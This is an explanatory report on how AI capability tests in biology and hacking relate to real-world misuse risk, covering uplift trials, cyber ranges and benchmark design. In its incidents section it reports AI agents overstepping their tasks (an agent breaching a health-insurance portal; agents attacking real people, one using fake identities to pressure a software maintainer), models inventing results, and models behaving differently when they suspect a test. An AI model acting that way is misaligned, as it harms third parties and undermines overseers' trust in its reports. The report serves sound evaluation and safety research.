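Hong and colleagues also found that the models often got details wrong, such as which components to choose from a collection for the DNA task and how to join them. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

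### Following 77 people through one task

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND examined the DNA task more closely, reviewing the AI group's conversations with the models and participants' laboratory notebooks.

In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. It therefore seemed that 44 people had known what to do but failed at the laboratory work, which would make hands-on skill the main obstacle.

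The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers counted again, based on what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
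| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a wrong choice that manual skill could not have fixed. The other 17 had chosen correctly but failed in the laboratory work. Because the models frequently gave incorrect advice on these choices, Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the low uplift may be partly due to the models' mistakes rather than to a lack of hands-on skill.

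The 41% success rate shows that a fair number of novices with the right plan could do the bench work. The figure is rough, because with only 29 people the margin of error runs from about 26% to 59%. It is also probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and so more likely to succeed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether those who chose wrongly would have failed anyway, and say only that the rate could be as high as 41%.

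Counting the last attempt may add a further bias. Someone who started with the right components, made a mistake at the bench and then tried different components would count as having chosen wrongly, even though the original problem was manual. Anyone who succeeded had, by definition, the right components in the successful attempt. The reanalysis could therefore misclassify some bench failures as planning failures.

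The 41% figure also does not measure uplift, because all 29 people had AI. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people completed the same task without AI, slightly more than the 12 of 77 who did so with it. The reanalysis helps explain why AI gave no advantage here, but it does not show that better advice from AI would have given one.

### Why newer models may help more

If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models should help more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and handle badly written questions better. Both changes should help novices in particular.

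As a rough calculation, suppose a model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right components and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the AI group, or 32%, would have completed the DNA task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The uplift ratio for that task would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.8. The gain would be smaller if the people who chose wrongly were also worse at lab work. It could be larger if a better model helped people correct their mistakes in the lab or persuaded some of the 17 who never requested materials to start.

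Newer models still have trouble with some important laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five models records from 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The best, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5. The criteria reflect what the original laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. Even so, the low scores suggest that these models are not yet reliable guides for someone who cannot judge their plans.

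A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the models had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist might give such a hint without thinking, but a novice would not know that one was needed. The research projects that Reilly and colleagues tested were more open-ended than the tasks in Active Site's trial, which had a fixed goal and well-known methods. Models may therefore become useful to novices for established procedures well before they can guide a new project.

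Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating and refining its study. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how many people had been working with the wrong components. If the models' advice was the main problem, 7% could be much too low.

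## Hacking: practice problems, simulated networks and real systems

An AI model can break into a computer network by itself, because hacking consists entirely of running programs and reading the results. Tests of hacking can therefore come much closer to the real activity than written tests of laboratory skill, since a model cannot grow cells by itself. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its most secure simulated company network in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they did so without human help, by routes that AISI had not planted. But nobody was defending the network, and most hacking tests resemble a real attack even less.

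### What each kind of test makes easier or harder

Researchers measure hacking skill with quiz questions, competition puzzles, simulated networks and, occasionally, live systems. All of these simplify a real attack in some way. They can also be harder than a real attack, usually because the tester limits the time, tools or computing power.

| Test | What it makes easier | What it may make harder |
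|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions | Every question has a known answer | No tools, and no chance to try an answer out |
| Competition puzzles | A flaw is certain to exist, nobody is watching, and the finish is clear | A small computing budget, basic tools, sometimes a single attempt |
| Simulated networks | The attacker often starts inside, and setting off alarms has no cost | A computing budget, and no employees to deceive |
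| Live systems | Staff know about the test and may let the attacker continue | Rules against causing damage or tricking people, and a short deadline |

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) used the quiz format, giving three leading models of the time 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot during an attack. The models refused at most 10% of the questions but answered only 33% to 55% correctly.

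In a capture-the-flag challenge, the contestant must break into a small practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The designer has planted a flaw in the system, so there is always one to find, and finding the text shows that the task is complete. An intruder on a real network may search for days where there is nothing to find, and must also decide what is worth taking. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these challenges are also too simple and represent defenders' monitoring poorly, which is why AISI began building whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges.

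### Expert-level puzzles since 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. By late 2025, the best models completed about half. In 2025, AISI tested the first model to complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience.

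This was a weaker result than human parity, because a model that solves one expert-level task may still fail most others. Scores soon rose. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a similar rate, 71.4%, for OpenAI's model.

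AISI also measures progress by how long a task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months

new length = old length × 2^(*m* ÷ *d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. At that rate, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year. In February 2026, AISI lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, which would raise the one-year figure to about 94 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

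The human baseline behind these figures is limited, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure the model's limits.

AISI also deliberately holds the scores down by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), compared with up to 100 million on its simulated networks. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length. The limit lets AISI compare models, but an attacker can use more tokens.

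Commercial testers have run into the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, calling the public benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater sells a competing way of testing, but he also says testers are still very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

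### When a low score reflects the tester

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes the opposite mistake, underestimating a model's capabilities. Meta had used hacking tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. When other researchers repeated some of the tests and worked harder to get the best performance, scores on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

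Stein-Perlman does not think the model was dangerous, so he agrees with Meta's conclusion, but Meta's argument does not support it. A test that can produce a score of either 5% or 100%, depending on who runs it, cannot show that a model lacks a skill. Scores can be too low because the tester left out an essential tool, or because the model stopped early or put its answer in the wrong format. A determined user would notice and fix these problems.

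The number of attempts matters too. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, giving its model one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. An attacker can often retry for little more than the cost of computing, although each failure on a monitored network gives the defenders another chance to notice.

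Even AISI, whose staff specialise in such tests, found that two weeks of work on the tools and instructions around one model raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The best setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens a basic setup needed.

Better elicitation does not help a reader who doesn't know which score would be worrying. OpenAI argued in 2025 that its models could not solve enough professional-level puzzles, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI never specified what score would indicate a dangerous capability.

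### Simulated company networks

A real attack has many stages, and each depends on earlier ones. The attack on AISI's simulated network The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In late 2025, models could often complete the easiest of the first three stages on one of AISI's simulated networks, but rarely the other two. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

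Puzzle scores would not have predicted this result. If a model had one try at each of 32 independent steps, and succeeded at each with the same 73% probability as on expert puzzles, it would complete the attack less than once in 20,000 runs. To complete it in 3 of 10 runs, it would need a 96% success rate per step. Either most of the steps are easier than expert puzzles, or the model is good at recovering from its mistakes.

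A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, but with so few attempts, chance could easily explain the rise. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. It never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure was poor evidence about whether it could attack that equipment.

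AISI's early ranges were easy to attack because the attacker started with access to the network, the designers had built a route through it, and there were no defenders. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. Its design follows many of the defensive practices that experts recommend, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed it. AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find.

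| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

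GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which suggests that it would beat this network at least three-quarters of the time. The runs are much weaker evidence of how many other networks it could beat, because they all had the same target.

The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests, so a member of the public could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In a typical run, an alert security team would have had more than 15 hours to spot the intruder.

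### One model, many scores

The various tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the result depends on the choice of test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In its most realistic test, FrontierCyber, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |
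| Irregular's complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench. Someone could quote that score or the Zero Energy result to argue that the model had mastered hacking, or quote its zero on Elite challenges to play down the danger, and the figures would be correct either way.

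Zero Energy exaggerates the difference between the two models because a run counts as a success only if the model completes the whole attack. A moderate improvement at each stage can therefore turn constant failure into constant success. FrontierCyber, which consists of many separate challenges, shows a large but more gradual improvement. Its difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard the challenges are for models, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

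The Elite result is reassuring only about attackers who need to solve such challenges. Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems, and OpenAI has classified the model as reaching its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### Agents and professionals on a live university network

In late 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al.) described a comparison on a network in everyday use. The network belonged to the computer science department of a large research university and had about 8,000 machines. The human baseline came from ten professional penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the flaws. Each received $2,000, a student-level account and up to ten hours to work.

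The researchers also ran six existing AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act over many steps. They added an agent of their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to several others and another component checks the findings. One version of ARTEMIS used only GPT-5, while the other combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The score was

total = sum over all flaws found of (technical complexity + severity)

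where severity ranged from 1 point for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. The table shows some of the contestants.

| Contestant | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Severity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 54 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 85.8 |
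| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 55% | 29 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 26 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 12 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The scoring rule rewarded technically difficult findings more than professional testers normally would, but the mixed version would still have come second on severity alone and third on the number of valid ones.

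Lin and colleagues contrast $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 version used only GPT-5, and five of the ten professionals outscored it. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so no agent in this study was both much cheaper than a professional and better than most of them.

The study also shows that a puzzle score may predict little about performance on a real network. On Cybench, a set of competition puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. On the university network, the same model scored nearly three times as many points with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. ARTEMIS mostly helps a model plan and keep track of a long job, which short puzzles don't require.

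Some of the differences between agents and people had little to do with hacking knowledge. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. But ARTEMIS found a flaw on an old server that all ten people missed because their modern browsers would not load the server's page. ARTEMIS also reported more false findings, once treating a failed login as successful. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, so its main weakness seemed to be in identifying what to look for.

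A real intruder would have faced more resistance, because the university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. But the rules prohibited deceiving staff or users, which is a common way into real networks, and ten hours is short, since most professional tests last one to two weeks. With only ten people and one run of each version of ARTEMIS, the exact ranking could easily have been different.

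AISI later tried something similar on a replica of its own research platform, with the same defences as the original. All the models it used found flaws worth fixing, according to AISI. Knowing about these flaws is more useful to a defender than a benchmark score.

### What capability scores leave out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a capability score covers only part of the risk. A full assessment also has to estimate how often attackers would use the capability and how much harm would result. In a simplified form,

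expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average harm per success

Hacking tests mostly address an attack's chance of success. The number of attempts depends on whether AI makes an operation cheaper, lets it reach more victims, reduces the skill it requires or helps it avoid detection. The harm depends on who the attackers are and whether AI lets them do something new.

Researchers had shown that models are good at writing phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. Yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reports of phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. An industry group counted a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the fraudsters, but they acknowledge that fraudsters' slow adoption of the models could also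 explain the figures.

They also apply the method to their own 100 questions. They rate a model that answers half of them correctly and rarely refuses as a moderate risk, because such a chatbot mainly speeds up known techniques for people who already have technical skills.

The paper discusses a good objection, that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. When the paper appeared in early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that their concern would grow if tools that automate the later stages of an attack became freely available. Models can now automate those stages in simulated networks. The most capable ones are not free to download, but AISI found that downloadable models had narrowed the gap in hacking skill, which stood at 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. AISI cautions that this does not show whether downloadable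 models will match the latest jumps.

To measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly assigned 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. The differences were generally not statistically significant, but, as in the laboratory trials, a moderate benefit remains possible.

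AI helped novices most at the beginning, perhaps by giving them enough basic knowledge or confidence to continue. Because of safeguards, half the people with AI had at least one request refused.

The trial ended in January 2026 and used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Three months later, a model completed AISI's 32-step attack on its own. The trial measured how much a model helps a person who does the hacking, but a novice whose model can do the whole job may hardly need to take part. The trial's results are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

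### Misuse by people and unintended action by agents

Criminals and governments began using AI models for hacking before the models scored well on benchmarks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group attacked about 30 targets and succeeded against a few. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes thousands of small tasks, carried out at a scale that no human team could match. Lin and colleagues note that leading models scored about 50% or less on several hacking benchmarks around that time.

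Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its results, much as ARTEMIS did on the university network. The attackers had to check its claims, which slowed them down but did not stop them. The report cannot show how much AI helped the group, since a state-sponsored group already has skilled hackers and nobody knows what this one would have achieved without Claude. AI probably helped it work faster and attack more targets.

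The incident in Australia was different because no person was trying to cause harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian outlet Information Age reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

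AISI had its own incident a month later, during a hacking exercise in which several models worked on simulated networks with open access to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

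The figure of 10 in 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave. Some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a setup error also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. But AISI notes that agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

Misuse and unintended action require different evidence. The danger of misuse depends on how many people want to cause harm, what they could do without AI, and whether safeguards stop them. The danger of unintended action depends on how often an agent oversteps its task, what systems it can reach, and how quickly someone notices. Checking who is using a model may stop a criminal, but it would not have stopped AISI's agents, because authorised researchers were running them. Hacking scores matter in both cases because a more skilled agent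 can do more damage, intended or not, but they do not measure how likely an agent is to try.

### Why so little separates a test from an attack

In the laboratory trials, a model gave advice, and a person still had to find materials, use equipment and repeat failed experiments. In a hacking test, a computer immediately carries out the model's commands. An agent that attacks a simulated server can send the same kind of commands to a real one if it has a connection. AISI's agents did not need to escape containment to reach real people, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools.

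Agents may not distinguish simulated networks from real systems. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

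Software is also cheap to copy. Suppose an attack costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and works against only one company in 100. Each success costs an average of $16,800, and an attacker with enough money can try all 100 companies at the same time. A laboratory cannot copy its staff and equipment this way. A success rate that would look harmless in a biology trial can therefore matter a great deal in hacking.

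Attackers still face obstacles that the tests leave out. They usually have to find a way into the network, they have to avoid defenders, and thieves have to turn what they take into money without getting caught. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers do, although a company that is slow to install updates gains little.

The similarity between hacking tests and real attacks also creates a problem for testers. Internet access makes a test more realistic but also lets an agent reach real targets. After the July incident, AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, with monitoring during tests and tighter limits on internet access.

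## Designing danger tests that reflect real misuse

An AI agent on a practice network can send the same commands it would send in a real attack. Few other tests of dangerous capabilities come that close to the harm they represent. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers to examine what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

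No test can fully reproduce real misuse, because testers won't carry out a biological attack to see whether it works. They can still decide which features of an attack matter most and preserve those in the test.

Suppose a technician in a teaching laboratory has a biology degree and follows written procedures well, but gets stuck whenever an experiment fails. The technician wants to make a dangerous virus and can't ask a colleague for help without attracting attention. A developer needs to know whether its new model would help the technician get past those failures.

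### Name the attacker, the harm and the missing step

The attacker here is a trained technician working alone, the harm is a dangerous virus, and the missing step is diagnosing failed experiments. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) write in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that without a sound threat model, an account of how the harm would come about, nobody can say "accurately and confidently" whether AI increases biological risk. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer also states which results would show that the model has the dangerous capability and which would show that it doesn't.

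The right test of a model depends on the attacker. A state laboratory already employs people who can diagnose failed experiments, so it may lack only an original idea. A complete beginner, near the bottom of the CSIS ladder, needs help with almost everything.

The attacker being modeled also affects which test method to use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares automated tests, expert red-teaming, and trials that measure uplift. Automated tests are easy to repeat and cover many topics, but they poorly represent the back-and-forth of real misuse. The technician would describe a failure, try the suggested fix and return with a new problem, so the developer needs an uplift trial.

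The developer may also have been wrong about which step was missing. In Active Site's laboratory trial, manual skill looked like the main obstacle to joining DNA until Rodriguez and colleagues found that many people had used the wrong components. They could tell only because participants had kept lab notebooks. A trial should therefore preserve notebooks and conversations with the model, even if its main result is a simple success rate.

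### Compare with people who resemble the attacker

The right human baseline for this case is a group of technicians with a search engine but no AI. Comparing the model with virologists who have doctorates would instead test whether it knows more than a specialist.

A third group, with a human expert on call, would let researchers compare the model's help with an expert's. If 20% of technicians fix their experiments alone, 40% with AI, and 60% with an expert on call, the model provides half the benefit of an expert. This is easier to interpret than a comparison between the model and the expert on a written test.

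Wei and colleagues (2025), whose work on human baselines underlies much of STREAM's guidance, found that samples are often too small and recommend calculating the required number of people beforehand. They also point out that testers often shorten or change a test before giving it to people, which makes the scores harder to compare. STREAM therefore recommends that developers disclose such changes, along with anything about recruitment that could bias the sample, such as taking every expert from the same research group.

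For the invented trial, researchers could adequately describe the baseline as 130 technicians with biology degrees and one to three years of laboratory work, recruited through advertisements in four cities, who each had two weeks and could use any website but no AI. Readers could then judge how closely the group resembles the attacker, which they cannot do from a phrase like "above human average", the kind that Wei and colleagues criticise.

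Developers have often left these details out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria and found noticeable gaps. It suggests that developers could easily fix some of them by copying one another's best practices.

### Test the person and the AI together

A trial that tests people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI can do more than measure uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a second ratio that shows whether the person adds anything to the model:

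S = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (the better of people alone and AI alone)

On the molecular biology questions in the novice study by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI scored about half as much as models alone, so S was about 0.5. The results of an uplift trial with such participants may be well below what a more trusting attacker would achieve with the same model.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found little good evidence from past trials. Of the nine public evaluations they list, four did not state the number of participants and only one released its data. They argue that red-teaming does not make up for this, because it usually ends once the model produces harmful content, without checking whether a person could use that content or could have found it with a search engine.

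Trials may also understate what skilled users can do, according to a researcher who helped run Active Site's trial and whose warning METR published. A trial's results depend on both the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it, and many people are slow to learn that skill. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a model more useful.

The developer can reduce this problem by training the technicians before the trial and adding a group with long experience using AI. If the experienced group does much better, the average result understates the danger from anyone willing to practise. But trials can also overstate danger, because they usually provide a working laboratory and the right materials. METR's author says nobody yet knows which error is larger.

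### Find a harmless substitute

The technicians in the trial cannot work with a dangerous virus. Researchers could instead give each of them several failed experiments with harmless bacteria and see how many they get to work. This still tests troubleshooting, but the result is useful only if how much AI helps with harmless bacteria predicts how much it would help with a dangerous virus.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether a harmless task is a valid substitute for a dangerous one. Researchers would score each task on features such as complexity, required knowledge and how easily others could detect it, then calculate how similar the two tasks are. In the paper's example, a protocol for making a harmless protein has a similarity of 0.78 to a plan for acquiring materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. The paper's formula converts that score into an 88% chance that the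 harmless task is a valid substitute.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the method is undeveloped. With the same settings, the formula gives two tasks with zero similarity a 68% chance of validity. The standard for validity is also low, because it requires a correlation of only 0.25 between the uplift on the two tasks. At that level, uplift on one task would account for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other.

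Better test settings would not remove the ethical obstacle, because a direct check requires measuring uplift on the harmful task itself. Researchers can check whether results on one harmless task predict results on another, but they then have to assume that the pattern extends to the harmful task. That assumption is reasonable for routine techniques that both tasks share, but much less so for anything specific to the dangerous material or for how secrecy and fear affect the person doing the work.

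### Use evidence as messy as the real thing

Photographs in scientific papers usually show experiments that worked and are chosen for clarity, while a technician will have blurred pictures of experiments that failed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to address this gap, with 100 routine tasks that use raw laboratory data.

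OpenAI built the benchmark with Ligo, an enzyme design company, according to DeepTech深科技's Chinese article *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). The tasks use data such as microscope images, instrument readings and photographs of bacterial colonies. A model has to interpret the data, find errors and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

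The individual mistakes are more useful than the totals for judging how the model would affect the technician. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly distinguished two patterns in the results but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its count was about 12% too high. An experienced scientist might notice either mistake, but a technician who relied on the model could lose a week.

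BioBasicsBench tests whether models can help scientists, so a high score does not by itself indicate danger. Its tasks, like the virology questions, also start after somebody has noticed the problem and collected the images.

Reilly and colleagues withheld what each laboratory had decided to do next, which preserved the uncertainty of a real decision. The records they used came from private archives, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answer on the internet.

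DeepTech深科技 describes another recent project, AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven models proposed recipes, equipment in two automated laboratories carried them out, and the models used the measurements to plan their next attempt. GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 for improving recipes in simulation and 16.5 in the real laboratories. A developer who tested it only in simulation would have been badly misled about its performance in a real laboratory.

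The researchers also introduced a hidden fault in how the equipment dispensed liquids. Models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Claude detected that an old recipe no longer gave the same result, but kept mixing measurements from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, also detected the inconsistency, but treated it as noise and never recovered.

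Diagnosing a hidden fault is close to what the technician needs, although these experiments involved tasks such as matching colours rather than growing viruses. A developer's test could likewise include faults that the technicians do not know about.

### Get the model's best performance

When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with more effort, one set of scores rose from 5% to 100%. Testers therefore have to report how hard they tried to get a high score. STREAM gives the example of an invented model that scores 47.3% in a standard test and 52.6% with better supporting software. It reaches 63.7% when it also has more computing resources and the tester keeps the best of five answers.

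The best of five is appropriate only if the attacker could recognise the best answer. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of five answers is right is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 83%

but a technician who can't tell them apart and picks one at random is still right only 30% of the time. Trying all five at the bench would work more often, at the cost of several weeks and more materials. Hackers are in a better position because a computer usually shows them immediately whether an attempt succeeded.

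The tester also needs to separate what a model can do from what its safeguards allow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests of "helpful-only" models, which lack the safeguards that make a model refuse requests. These tests show what an attacker might get by stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. A second test, with the safeguards on, shows how well they work.

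SecureBio found a problem with GPT-6.2 Astra by testing several versions. One benchmark asks for help getting around the checks that companies apply to DNA orders. With the separate automatic filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The filters had hidden this weakness in the released configuration, and the early model would have refused few requests from an attacker who got past them.

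### When a model recognises the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour, about 9% of the transcripts contained remarks showing that the model suspected a test. This count may be too low, because models can also recognise a test without writing that down.

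*SayDo* (2026) examined how models' suspicion that they were being tested affected safety in simulated robot tasks. Models voiced suspicion in 19% of the hazardous tasks that required a single response and in 6% of those that required a series of actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the suspicious episodes, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion and 39% of those where it did not. This difference does not prove that suspicion made it safer, because the most obviously dangerous tasks might also look the most like tests.

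If suspicion did cause the difference and occurred in a fifth of a model's episodes, the test would give an unsafe rate of 36% when the true rate was 39%. That error is modest, but it could become large if a model recognised most tests. Suspicion also does not always change what a model does. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but still followed the instruction to pour a liquid.

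In the technicians' trial, the model would have little to distinguish them from other users, since they would ask ordinary questions about real failed experiments. Automated tests lack this protection against being recognised. For those, *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that limits the developer's conclusion to the conditions tested. The developer might then claim only that the model refused harmful requests when it showed no sign of recognising a test, rather than that it refuses them in general.

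### Decide in advance what the result would change

Before the trial, the developer should write down what it will do after each possible result. For example, it could add protections if AI raises the technicians' success rate from 20% to 40%. OpenAI had no such rule for the simulated laboratory test that Sequitur Research ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the system card that Turner quotes.

Vaccaro and colleagues want a trial to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. This is stricter than the usual 80%, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

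n = 13 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The 13 comes from the required 95% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance level.

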